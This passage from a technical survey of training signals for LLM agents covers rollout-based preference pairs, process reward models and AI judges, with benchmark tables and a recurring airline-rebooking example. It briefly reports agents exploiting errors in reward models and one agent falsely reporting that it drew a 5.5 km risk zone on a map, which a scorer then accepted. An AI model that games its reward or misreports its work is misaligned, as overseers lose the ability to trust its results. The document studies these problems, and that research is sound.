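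HPL trains on these pairs in three phases, starting with short groups where the expert's version is clearly better and later adding longer groups and smaller differences. It also keeps the imitation, trajectory-level and step-level losses that IPR uses, so the difference between their scores is roughly what the groups and the curriculum add. With the 7-billion-parameter model, IPR averaged 63.8 and HPL 67.3. HPL with the groups but no curriculum scored 65.3, so both parts seem to help. Removing the group-level loss hurt performance more than removing either the trajectory-level or step-level loss.

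Dividing trajectories into meaningful subtasks mattered less than one might expect. Cutting them into blocks of three steps, without using GPT-4o, still gave 66.3. Comparing groups also takes fewer rollouts, because a trajectory contains fewer groups than steps. Collecting the group-level pairs in ALFWorld took about 200,000 model calls, compared with 750,000 for IPR.

Gao, Sun and colleagues offer a proof that group-level training has much lower variance than the alternatives, with only a small added bias. It does not say much about these experiments. The bias stays below $\epsilon$ if the group length $k$ is at least

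$$k(\epsilon) = \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The tasks give a reward only at the end, which calls for a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the paper's $\beta = 0.3$, the formula requires groups of about 640 steps, while ALFWorld attempts stop after 30. The proof also treats groups from the same trajectory as independent because they do not overlap, although an early mistake can affect every group that follows. The experimental results are better evidence for the method than the proof.

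### What it means for an action to win

A human preference label records which action a person considers better. The labels in these methods record other things:

| Method | What makes one side the winner |
|---|---|
| IPR | The expert did it, and the scorer succeeds more often afterwards |
| Agent Q | Attempts through it succeed more often, and a language model ranks it higher |
| ReachAgent | It lies on a shorter or more complete route |
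| Agentic-DPO | The expert did it |
| SDPO | The conversation that followed received a higher score |
| HPL | The expert did it, with rollouts measuring by how much it was better |

Methods that always label the expert's action as the winner cannot capture cases where the agent's action was better. If the agent's action leads to success 60% of the time and the expert's 50%, IPR will usually discard the pair, and any such pair it keeps will have the wrong label.

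Labels from rollouts can also mislead the agent because restoring the environment restores facts that the agent cannot see, such as the customer's type of ticket. Suppose 60% of customers have tickets that allow changes. For them, rebooking at once succeeds 85% of the time and checking first succeeds 80%, because the extra step adds a chance of error. For the other customers, rebooking at once always fails and checking first still succeeds 80% of the time. Overall, checking first succeeds 80% of the time and rebooking at once succeeds 51%. Yet even with perfectly accurate rollouts, rebooking at once would be the preferred action in 60% of the pairs, and DPO would train the agent to skip the check.

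The mistake arises because a pair records which action scored higher but not by how much. In this example, requiring a gap of at least 10 points would fix it by removing all the pairs that favour rebooking. Methods that train on the estimated values keep the size of the gap. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts these values into a target probability for each action. Training stops adjusting the policy once it matches the targets, whereas training on a hard preference keeps widening the gap between the two actions' probabilities. The paper also notes that a few sampled actions cover only a small part of what a language model could do next.

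Pairs also represent ties poorly. If three actions from one state all lead to success, their outcomes give no reason to rank one above another. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) therefore keeps all the successful branches as valid alternatives and contrasts them only with the failures.

Even perfect estimates of success would not always match what people want. When a ticket allows changes, rollouts give the fare check no credit, although the airline might still require it. ReachAgent labels the shorter of two working routes as better, but a phone owner might prefer the longer one if it includes a chance to review the order before paying.

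## Process reward models for agents

Rollouts from step 3 of the flight change measure how well a fare check works for one customer, and the developer has to run new ones for the next customer. A process reward model (PRM) is a network trained on outcomes that developers have already collected, so they can reuse those results to score actions in states the data never covered. A PRM scores actions without executing them, so it can also assess steps in a live booking system that cannot be reset.

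### From correct steps to promising ones

PRMs were first developed for mathematical reasoning. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the steps of a solution with feedback on its final answer, and Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the annotators with rollouts, labelling each step by whether the rollouts from it reach the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a variant that needs fewer rollouts because it uses binary search to find the first wrong step.

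Lightman's labels mark whether a step is correct, while Math-Shepherd's estimate its value, meaning the chance that it leads to a correct result. A logically correct step does not always raise that chance. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* makes the same distinction between PRMs that judge correctness and PRMs that estimate value.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that value is a better target than correctness for agents, because their decisions are not clearly right or wrong. For example, an agent can recover from clicking the wrong link by pressing the back button. If it has to log in before posting a comment, it must first leave the page where the comment belongs, which looks like a step away from the goal. A PRM for agents therefore usually estimates $Q(s,a)$, the average final result after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

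Another difference is that an agent cannot be sure what a tool or a customer will return, whereas the next state in a mathematical solution is known in advance (Choudhury, 2025, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*). The score for a question to the customer therefore has to average over the possible answers.

Value also reflects how much a mistake lowers the chance of success. A needless search and a forbidden rebooking might both count as "incorrect", but the search might lower that chance from 0.80 to 0.78, while the rebooking, which the airline cannot undo, might lower it to zero.

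### Where the labels come from

Human step labels, such as those in AgentProcessBench, record what a person thinks of the step itself, but they are scarce. Developers can instead use rollouts to label a step, either with the share that succeed or with a 1 if any succeeds and a 0 otherwise. Xi and colleagues used the second rule when they tested Math-Shepherd's method on agents.

That rule discards most of the information about value. If 30% of jobs succeed after rebooking at once, as in the earlier example, then with 16 rollouts the rule labels rebooking 1 with probability $1 - 0.7^{16} = 99.7\%$. Even an action that succeeds 10% of the time is labeled 1 with probability 81%.

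A soft label keeps the share. The network's score $Q_\phi(s,a)$ then lies between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}\,\log Q_\phi(s,a) + (1-\hat{Q})\,\log\big(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated success rate. If the data contains several noisy labels for the same action, the best score is their average. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), a paper on mathematical PRMs, adds that uncertain labels near 0.5 have less influence on the network than confident ones near 0 or 1. However, one success in two rollouts gives the same label as 100 in 200, so a soft label does not show how reliable it is.

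Temporal-difference learning needs no extra rollouts. It corrects each step's score using the scores of later steps in the same attempt. Write $q_t$ for the network's current score for step $t$, and put the true outcome in place of the last score. Without discounting, the method that Xi and colleagues use sets the label for step $t$ to

$$\hat{Q}_t = q_t + \lambda\,(q_{t+1}-q_t) + \lambda^2\,(q_{t+2}-q_{t+1}) + \dots,$$

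with $\lambda = 0.95$. Suppose that the network scores the fare check at 0.60 and the next step at 0.70, and the step after that completes the job. The check's new label is $0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.9025 \times 0.30 = 0.97$. If the job had failed, the label would have been 0.06. The labels in short jobs therefore stay close to the final outcome. For a step 20 places before the end, the outcome has a weight of only 0.36, and the network's own estimates make up the rest.

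Xi and colleagues also train the network to match the change in value from one step to the next, which they call progress:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\,\big((q_t - q_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big)^2\Big].$$

The change equals the advantage of step $t$ only if the environment is deterministic, as they assume. In a conversation, it also includes random variation in the customer's answers.

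Developers can also train the scorer on contrasts instead of step labels. Choudhury's InversePRM is trained to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's own, using the difference between the scores of consecutive steps. On ALFWorld, the household simulator, an agent trained to imitate 10,000 expert demonstrations succeeded 63.4% of the time. An agent trained with InversePRM on the same number of demonstrations reached 86.6% after two rounds, compared with 91.0% for the expert. SWEET-RL, described below, bases its contrasts on outcomes.

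### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury's main method has the same name as Xi and colleagues' but is a different procedure. Each round has three stages:

1. The current policy attempts many tasks, several times each. For every action, the label $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the average discounted reward over all the attempts that took that action in that exact state.
2. A PRM learns to predict these labels with the soft cross-entropy loss.
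3. The policy trains against the PRM, with a penalty for drifting from the previous round's policy.

The method relies on repeated attempts happening to pass through the same intermediate state, so it never restores the environment to one. Such overlap is common in the opening steps of a text game but rare later on. Many labels therefore come from a single attempt, and the network has to average by generalising across similar states.

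The penalty in stage 3 is measured relative to the previous round's policy because the PRM was trained on that policy's attempts and may be unreliable on very different ones. Choudhury carries out this stage with online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses to the same state, the PRM ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranked pair with the DPO loss.

The table shows success rates on unfamiliar ALFWorld games for Llama 3.2 3B. In the last column, the agent draws 16 candidates at every turn and takes the one with the highest PRM score.

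| Policy | One candidate per turn | Best of 16 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| Round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| Round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

With the same prompt and no training, GPT-4o reached 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%. The same PRM chose among the candidates in the first two rows, but it added 3 points to the first policy and more than 10 to the second, perhaps because a scorer can only pick a good action if the policy proposes one.

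Choudhury also tested training the PRM on pairs of actions. Two actions from the same state form a pair if their estimated values differ by at least a set margin, and the PRM trains with the Bradley–Terry loss. The resulting agents performed about as well as those trained with absolute scores. This result may understate the benefit of pairs, because the pairwise version could use only states with several recorded actions and so had less data. It still shows that a developer who has outcomes but few pairs can train a useful scorer.

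### Turning scores back into pairs

A PRM can produce step-level pairs for any state. Suppose the airline agent proposes four actions at step 3, and the PRM scores them like this:

| Proposed action | PRM score |
|---|---|
| Check the fare rules | 0.80 |
| Search for Thursday flights | 0.78 |
| Ask for the booking reference again | 0.70 |
| Rebook at once | 0.51 |

With a minimum gap of 0.15, the developer keeps three pairs, in which checking, searching and asking are each preferred to rebooking, and discards the other combinations as too close.

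The scores for checking and rebooking are the overall success rates from the hidden-fares example in the previous section. In that example, most pairs built directly from rollouts wrongly favoured rebooking. A PRM receives only the transcript, which is identical for both kinds of customer, so its best prediction for each action is the average success rate over both kinds. Every pair it produces from these two actions therefore favours checking.

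This advantage depends on training data that covers many customers and on the PRM having learned the averages accurately. The pairs also inherit the PRM's errors, which are consistent across similar states, unlike the random errors in separate rollouts.

### SWEET-RL: a critic with the answer in hand

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the scorer information that the agent lacks. In its benchmark, ColBench, an agent writes a Python function or designs a web page with a simulated human collaborator. The first message leaves out details, such as how the function should treat edge cases, and the agent has up to ten rounds to ask about them. The collaborator answers using a reference solution that the agent never receives. Ten hidden unit tests then check whether the function is correct.

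The scorer, called a critic, also receives the reference solution, written $c$. It is a language model with parameters $\theta$ that defines the advantage of a reply $a_t$ with $L$ tokens as

$$A_\theta(s_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}.$$

A reply scores well if training has made its words more probable, given the conversation and the reference solution. No label exists for single turns. The critic learns from pairs of complete conversations about the same task, where the one with the higher final reward wins:

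$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^w,a_t^w,c) - \beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^l,a_t^l,c)\Big).$$

When replies are predictable, comparing these sums is equivalent to comparing the conversations' rewards, because of the same cancellation that makes Xiong and colleagues' multi-turn DPO exact.

The loss closely resembles trajectory-level DPO and, like it, does not indicate which turn decided the result. The critic has to infer that from many pairs. The reference solution helps because the critic can compare a proposed line of code or a question directly with what the task requires.

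In the second stage, the agent writes 16 candidate replies at each recorded turn without access to $c$. The critic ranks them, and a random reply from the top half and one from the bottom half become a pair for ordinary DPO. This stage needs no further conversations.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Functions passing all tests | Web pages, win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
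| Imitating its own successes | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

GPT-4o also passed all tests for 40.4% of the functions. Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL's result dropped to 31.2%, below plain trajectory-level DPO, so the extra information accounts for the whole advantage. Replacing the log-probabilities with a separate numerical output gave 36.2%. Without division by the length $L$, the agent wrote increasingly short replies and its success rate fell to 3.6%. The critic also needs enough training data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL scored 27.6%, below trajectory-level DPO at 30.6%.

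These tests do not rule out the risk that a critic with access to the answer will reward lucky guesses over gathering information. If the hidden information $c$ were the customer's fare, most of the critic's pairs would again favour rebooking and teach an agent that cannot see the fare to skip the check. In ColBench, a lucky guess about an edge case could outrank a sensible question. The results suggest that better credit assignment outweighs this problem there, but it might not where wrong guesses do more harm. The critic also cannot help once the agent is deployed, because a real customer's request has no reference solution.

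### PAIR: reading step quality from activations

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's steps with a probe instead of a separate language model. The probe is a simple logistic regression that learns to predict whether a step is correct, using numbers that the agent's own model computes while writing that step.

Earlier probes mostly used the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. Kim and colleagues show that these probes fail after the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the airline agent misreads the reservation and writes that the ticket allows changes. Rebooking now fits the transcript, while going back to check the fare contradicts it. When they built a test from such cases, hidden-state probes either did no better than chance or ranked correcting the mistake below continuing with it. A reward based on these probes would discourage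 the agent from correcting itself.

Probes on attention held up better. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text, and PAIR summarises them with four statistics per attention head, such as the share of attention that goes to earlier turns. On error-free transcripts, however, attention probes did worse than hidden-state probes. PAIR therefore combines the two in sequence:

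$$s_{\text{bc}} = \sigma(w_1^\top h + b_1), \qquad s_{\text{final}} = \sigma\big(w_2^\top [a_{\text{attn}};\, s_{\text{bc}}] + b_2\big).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the step, and $s_{\text{bc}}$ measures how well the step fits the preceding text. The second regression adjusts that score using the attention statistics $a_{\text{attn}}$. Its training data includes transcripts in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote one earlier turn to contain an error. The paper describes the first probe's training data as error-free in one place and mixed in another, which leaves some doubt about how distinct the two scores are.

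PAIR ranks a correct step above an incorrect one about 81% of the time on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use web services, compared with 77% for a probe on the last hidden state. PAIR's score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

In reinforcement learning with GRPO, PAIR does not use the score directly, since attempts at the same task tend to get similar scores. It adds a bonus for improving on the average of earlier steps, and with $\bar{s}$ for that average, the reward is

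$$r_t = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(s_t) + 5\,(s_t - \bar{s})\big),$$

where $s_t$ is a softened version of $s_{\text{final}}$ and logit is the inverse of $\sigma$. A step that scores 0.8 after an average of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.92, and a step that scores 0.6 after an average of 0.8 gets 0.36.

Using Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and colleagues compared success rates over three training runs:

| Reward for GRPO | GTA (general tool tasks) | ToolBench |
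|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5% ± 5.5 | 38.8% ± 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini scoring each step | 23.9% ± 4.2 | 42.0% ± 2.8 |
| PAIR without the bonus | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PAIR | 24.9% ± 4.2 | 45.0% ± 2.5 |

PAIR's lead over the AI judge on GTA is well within the variation between runs. Without the bonus, PAIR scores slightly below the judge on both benchmarks, and the judge did not get an equivalent bonus. The results support PAIR as a substitute for a small judge model that needs much less compute, but they are only weak evidence that it is more accurate. The probes also stay fixed while training changes the model whose activations they use, so their accuracy may decline over a long run.

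### Choosing, searching and rewarding

Developers use PRM scores in three ways. The simplest is best-of-N, in which the agent makes several attempts and the one with the best score is kept. This works for a report or a program, but an airline cannot run 16 attempts at rebooking and keep the best unless all of them take place in a copy of its system. Choudhury's version avoids this problem by comparing candidates at each turn and executing only the winner.

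Search uses the scores while several attempts are under way. In beam search, the agent proposes several actions from each surviving state, and the PRM decides which of the results to keep. Choudhury considers this impractical for agents because nobody can list the future states in advance. Xi and colleagues used it successfully, but in simulators that respond predictably and allow several branches at once. They kept eight states and tried eight actions from each:

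| Qwen2.5-3B | WebShop | BabyAI (grid world) | TextCraft (crafting game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with a model of final outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a PRM, value only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with a PRM, value and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test set had 100 tasks or fewer. The lead of more than 20 points on WebShop is too large to be due to chance, but the lead on BabyAI is negligible. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the progress term added only 5 points on WebShop.

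The third use is as a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback at every step of reinforcement learning. Adding up estimates of success would reward delay, since 20 steps that each score 0.8 total 16, while five such steps total 4. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over an attempt and gives the average and the true outcome equal weight. The resulting data-analysis agent did better on two benchmarks than one trained on outcomes alone. According to the survey of reward models, PRMs often beat outcome models at choosing among attempts in multi-step reasoning, but outcome rewards sometimes work better in reinforcement learning, partly because policies learn to exploit errors in PRMs.

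### Steps that explore

An agent analysing an unfamiliar data file may guess a column name, get an error and then look up the right name. Qiu and colleagues collected steps like this from attempts that ended in the correct answer and had three general PRMs score them. The PRMs often gave these steps low scores, as if the error were fatal. They also missed silent errors, where code runs but produces the wrong result. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map that did not contain it, and the PRM accepted the step.

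DataPRM is a scorer that can run code to inspect the data before it judges a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to an error that the agent can correct, and 0 to an error that the agent cannot recover from. The 0.5 differs from AgentProcessBench's neutral label, which would not cover a wrong guess. A language model assigned the training labels and matched human experts on 86 of 100 checked steps.

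When a large Qwen3 model made 16 attempts at each task in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, DataPRM's choices among them were correct 40.9% of the time. Choosing the most common answer gave 38.0%, and using a mathematical PRM 18 times DataPRM's size gave 29.1%. Most of DataPRM's lead over the mathematical PRM comes from training on data analysis, since a version that could not run code and had no middle score still reached 38.9%. Running code raised this to 39.8%. Adding the middle score, which treats exploration separately, raised it by a further 1.1 points, so the benefit of that score, if real, is small in this test.

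### General scorers against tool-specific ones

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, tested scorers directly on 984 step-level pairs from four tool-use benchmarks. They built the pairs in two ways:

- **Offline:** a model receives the reference solution up to some step and proposes the next action. If its proposal differs in substance from the reference action, the two form a pair. The environment never executes the proposal.
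- **Online:** a model attempts the whole task. If it fails, a language model with access to the reference finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected action, which becomes the better side of the pair.

A reference solution is rarely the only good one, so three language models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better. Pairs were kept if all three models agreed that it was and removed if all three agreed that it was not, and people checked some of the split votes. People agreed with the models on 96 of 100 sampled pairs that had passed.

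The scorers had to pick the better action, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Math-Shepherd (mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| WebShepherd (web navigation) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
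| ToolPRM, supervised | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM, reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Process reward models built for mathematics and web navigation did no better than guessing on average. ToolPRM, a Qwen3-4B model trained on pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox, had the best average. Reinforcement learning also improved its choices on the two benchmarks it had not trained on, while plain supervised training made its choices on GTA worse than the untrained model's.

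Li and colleagues conclude that scorers for tool use need specialised training, but ToolPRM's overall lead comes entirely from BFCL. On the other three benchmarks it averages 76.0%, against 84.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 84.5% for GPT-5. BFCL has unusual rules, such as a copy command that works only within the current folder, and ToolPRM may have learned these from its training pairs. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku also score below 50% on BFCL, which is odd because both helped to check the labels. Either many BFCL pairs had split votes, or the models' judgements depend heavily on how the question is asked.

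Models with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench's pairs also improved the agent more when they chose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Models with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without a scorer.

### Noise in rollout labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that PRMs trained on rollout labels judged steps less well than PRMs trained on labels from an AI judge or from people. This is mainly because a model can recover from a wrong step, or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the step is then labeled as good. The paper started from 860,000 samples and kept the roughly 40% where the rollouts and the AI judge located the error at the same step. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, PRMs trained on this subset did much better than those trained on all the rollout labels,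 and about as well as those trained on the judge's labels. The three versions hardly differed at choosing among complete solutions.

Part of this problem disappears for agents. If the aim is to predict success, a wrong step that the agent reliably repairs should get a high score, and scoring by rollouts gives it one. Rollout scores still have the sampling error discussed in the previous section, and they still miss misconduct that doesn't affect the final result.

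Experiments with agents only partly support the finding. Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 attempts, and the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the PRM. Blending the labels with advantages estimated from 70,000 attempts by a reference policy stabilized training and raised success to 82%. The result shows that noisy outcome labels can harm an agent, but it does not show that labels from a judge or a person would have done better.

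Xi and colleagues found that temporal-difference labels beat rollout labels while using about half as many tokens on WebShop. In the widest beam search on that benchmark, the PRM trained on temporal-difference labels scored 76.0 and the one trained on rollout labels scored 70.5. But their rollout labels followed the any-success rule, which gives nearly every recoverable step a 1. Labeling steps with average success rates instead might have closed some of the gap.

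Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of filtering DataPRM's training data. With 16 attempts per task, all three lowered accuracy, from 40.9% to between 39.3% and 40.0%. They suggest that filtering removed useful variety along with the errors. Their labels came from a language model instead of rollouts, so the result does not contradict the mathematical finding, but it is a reason not to assume that agreement filters will help agents too. None of these three experiments compares rollout labels with human labels on the same agent steps, which would settle the question.

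## AI judges in place of human raters

Rollouts and the scorers trained on them need tasks whose final result a program can check. When no such check exists, a developer can ask another language model which of two actions is better. This judge can also apply criteria that the final result doesn't reveal, such as whether the agent had the customer's consent.

The idea comes from work on chat models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a language model choose which of two replies followed them better. Those choices replaced human labels about harmful content, but people still compared replies for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They found that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI preferences about as much as those from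 a model trained on human ones. Both papers dealt with single replies.

### What a judge sees and returns

A model that judges an agent's step usually receives the task, the transcript so far, the candidate actions and some written criteria. Some developers add the result of each action, and some add the correct answer. At step 3 of the flight change, a judge that sees only the two actions has to predict what each would lead to, as a human rater would. If it also sees the results, it is shown the fare rules in one case and a confirmed booking in the other. It may well prefer the confirmed booking unless its criteria include the airline's policy.

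The criteria given to an AI judge can be very detailed. For agents that operate a computer, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks the judge which subgoals each step aims at, whether those subgoals are feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes them.

A judge can compare two actions, which gives a preference pair directly, or score each one. With scores, the developer pairs two actions only if their scores differ by enough. Suppose one action is right and the other wrong, and a lenient judge approves the right one 95% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge orders the actions correctly in $0.95 \times 0.70 = 66.5\%$ of cases and incorrectly in $0.05 \times 0.30 = 1.5\%$. With this lenient judge, the developer loses the other 32% of pairs to ties, but about 98% of the pairs that remain are correct.

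The calculation is less reassuring if the judge's errors are systematic. If the judge always prefers rebooking immediately to checking the fare first, no pairs will favour the fare check, and the agent will never learn to check.

### Five candidates at every step

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning*, used a judge that compares. Their method, SPORT, trains an agent that answers questions about images and documents by writing code to call tools, such as web search or an object detector. The agent is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model that has already learned to imitate 20,000 trajectories. Training then works like this:

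1. A language model invents a task, and the pipeline finds or generates the files it needs.
2. At each step, the agent proposes $n = 5$ actions and executes all of them.
3. The judge reads the task, the history, the five actions and their results, and picks the best action.
4. The best action forms a pair with each of the other four, and the agent continues from it.
5. After a batch of tasks, DPO trains the agent on the pairs, and the improved agent starts on new tasks.

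A task with $m$ steps and $n$ candidate actions per step gives $m(n-1)$ pairs, so a four-step task with five candidates per step gives 16. The four pairs from each step all depend on one verdict by the judge, which implies that the whole data set of about 16,000 pairs rests on about 4,000 verdicts. If the judge picks the second-best action, one of the four pairs is wrong, and if it picks the worst, all four are.

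This takes much less computation than running rollouts. For a 20-step job, SPORT would execute 100 actions and use 20 verdicts to produce 80 pairs, whereas the earlier example needed 320 rollouts to compare two actions at each step. But the judge evaluates only the immediate result of each action. The method also requires tools that are safe to call five times, which rules out live bookings.

SPORT raised the share of correct answers from 53.9% to 60.3% on GTA, a benchmark of tool-use tasks with images, and from 17.0% to 20.6% on GAIA. Li and colleagues also tried DPO with GPT-4o's trajectories as winners and the agent's own outputs as losers. With the same number of pairs, this reached only 55.1% on GTA. That control used a fixed set of existing tasks, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

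Many of the judge's choices were probably easy, since the code in 82% of the rejected actions produced an error, compared with 18% of the chosen ones. A program could have detected those errors. Measuring what the judge adds would require training a second agent on pairs labeled only by whether the code produced an error.

The same problem affects the evidence that SPORT's judge agrees with people. Twenty researchers each chose between candidate actions at 50 steps, and 82% of their choices matched the judge's. People and models can both recognise failed code, so they may agree less often when comparing two actions that run.

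### Scoring against a known answer

Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, used GPT-4o to score an agent's possible actions. They wanted an agent small enough to run on a personal computer, so they started from UI-TARS-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots and chooses clicks and keystrokes. For each recorded situation, the agent proposed ten next actions. They then gave GPT-4o all ten along with the correct action, and it scored each proposal from 0 to 100.

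Two rules turned the scores into pairs. The first pairs the correct action with every proposal that scored below 80. The second pairs any two proposals with different scores, and the higher score wins. Most proposals scored 0, and very few scored above 50. If nine proposals score 0 and one scores 20, the second rule produces nine pairs, all with a poor action as the winner.

The table shows success rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, averaged over three runs.

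| Training pairs | Up to 15 steps | Up to 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Correct action against poor proposals | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Higher-scoring against lower-scoring proposals | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Both kinds | 9.3% | 8.2% |

With 15 steps, the best version solved about nine more tasks than the original agent. With 50 steps, the advantage almost disappeared. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over longer runs, and they had hardware failures during some of the 50-step tests. Alternatively, training may have mainly taught the agent to use fewer steps on tasks it could already solve when given more.

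Judging was much easier here than in SPORT because the judge could compare each proposal with the correct action. The first rule hardly needs a judge because it resembles Agentic-DPO, where the expert's action is always preferred. GPT-4o mainly excludes proposals that are as good as the reference.

### Contrasts over several turns

A reward model trained only on judged pairs of single steps cannot learn to recognise conversations that go wrong gradually. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that ordinary preference data has the same limitation. They say widely used data sets consist largely of single-turn pairs and pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn, because these are easier to collect. They use Skywork, a set of about 80,000 pairs, as a typical example.

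MUSIC adds pairs that differ over several turns. It takes the opening of an existing conversation and continues it twice, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In one version, the assistant answers the user's requests normally. In the other, at every turn, it slightly changes the user's request and writes a good answer to the changed request, so the conversation is fluent but the replies keep failing to address what the user asked. The method makes this second version worse on purpose, so no judge compares the two.

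Li and colleagues trained one reward model on 73,000 Skywork pairs and another on those plus 31,000 MUSIC pairs. Each model then chose an assistant's replies over three turns, from two, four or eight candidates per turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model, and that model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates. Adding the MUSIC pairs also raised overall accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of single replies, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

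Gemini generated the training data and also judged the results, so the MUSIC-trained model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The comparison also doesn't show whether the contrasts over several turns helped or any 31,000 extra pairs from Gemini would have helped as much.

Convincing mistakes are harder to create deliberately for tool use. For ToolPRMBench, Li and colleagues inserted wrong actions into correct tool-use trajectories and trained scorers on the resulting pairs. Accuracy rose by more than 22% in relative terms on GTA but hardly changed on ToolTalk, a benchmark of conversations that involve tools.

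### How accurate judges are on single steps

AgentProcessBench includes a human label of correct, neutral or wrong for every step, so AI judges can be compared directly with human raters. Fan and colleagues gave its trajectories to 20 models and measured their step accuracy and first-error accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge finds the same first wrong step as the annotators, or agrees with them that there is none. The table shows a selection of the results.

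| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The best result is close to the 84% that people reached when they labelled steps without help.

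Most other judges look worse given how common correct steps are. By a rough calculation from the published counts, about 63% of all steps are labeled "correct", so a judge that approved every step would match that figure in step accuracy. GPT-5.2's thinking version scores only 8 points higher, and Llama 3.3 70B scores lower.

AI judges also tend to label too many steps correct. Fan and colleagues found this in both models they examined in detail, Gemini and Qwen3-30B, and the tendency was stronger in Qwen. The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled correct or confused with wrong ones. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so these mistakes barely affect the overall score. They matter more for an agent that has to explore, because a judge that mistakes a reasonable search for an error will discourage searching.

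Harder tasks reduce a judge's ability to find the first error more than its ability to judge individual steps. Gemini's non-thinking version lost 3 points of step accuracy but 17 points of first-error accuracy between HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, and the harder GAIA. A small Qwen3 model lost 23 points of step accuracy and 29 to 30 points of first-error accuracy.

### Choosing among eight attempts

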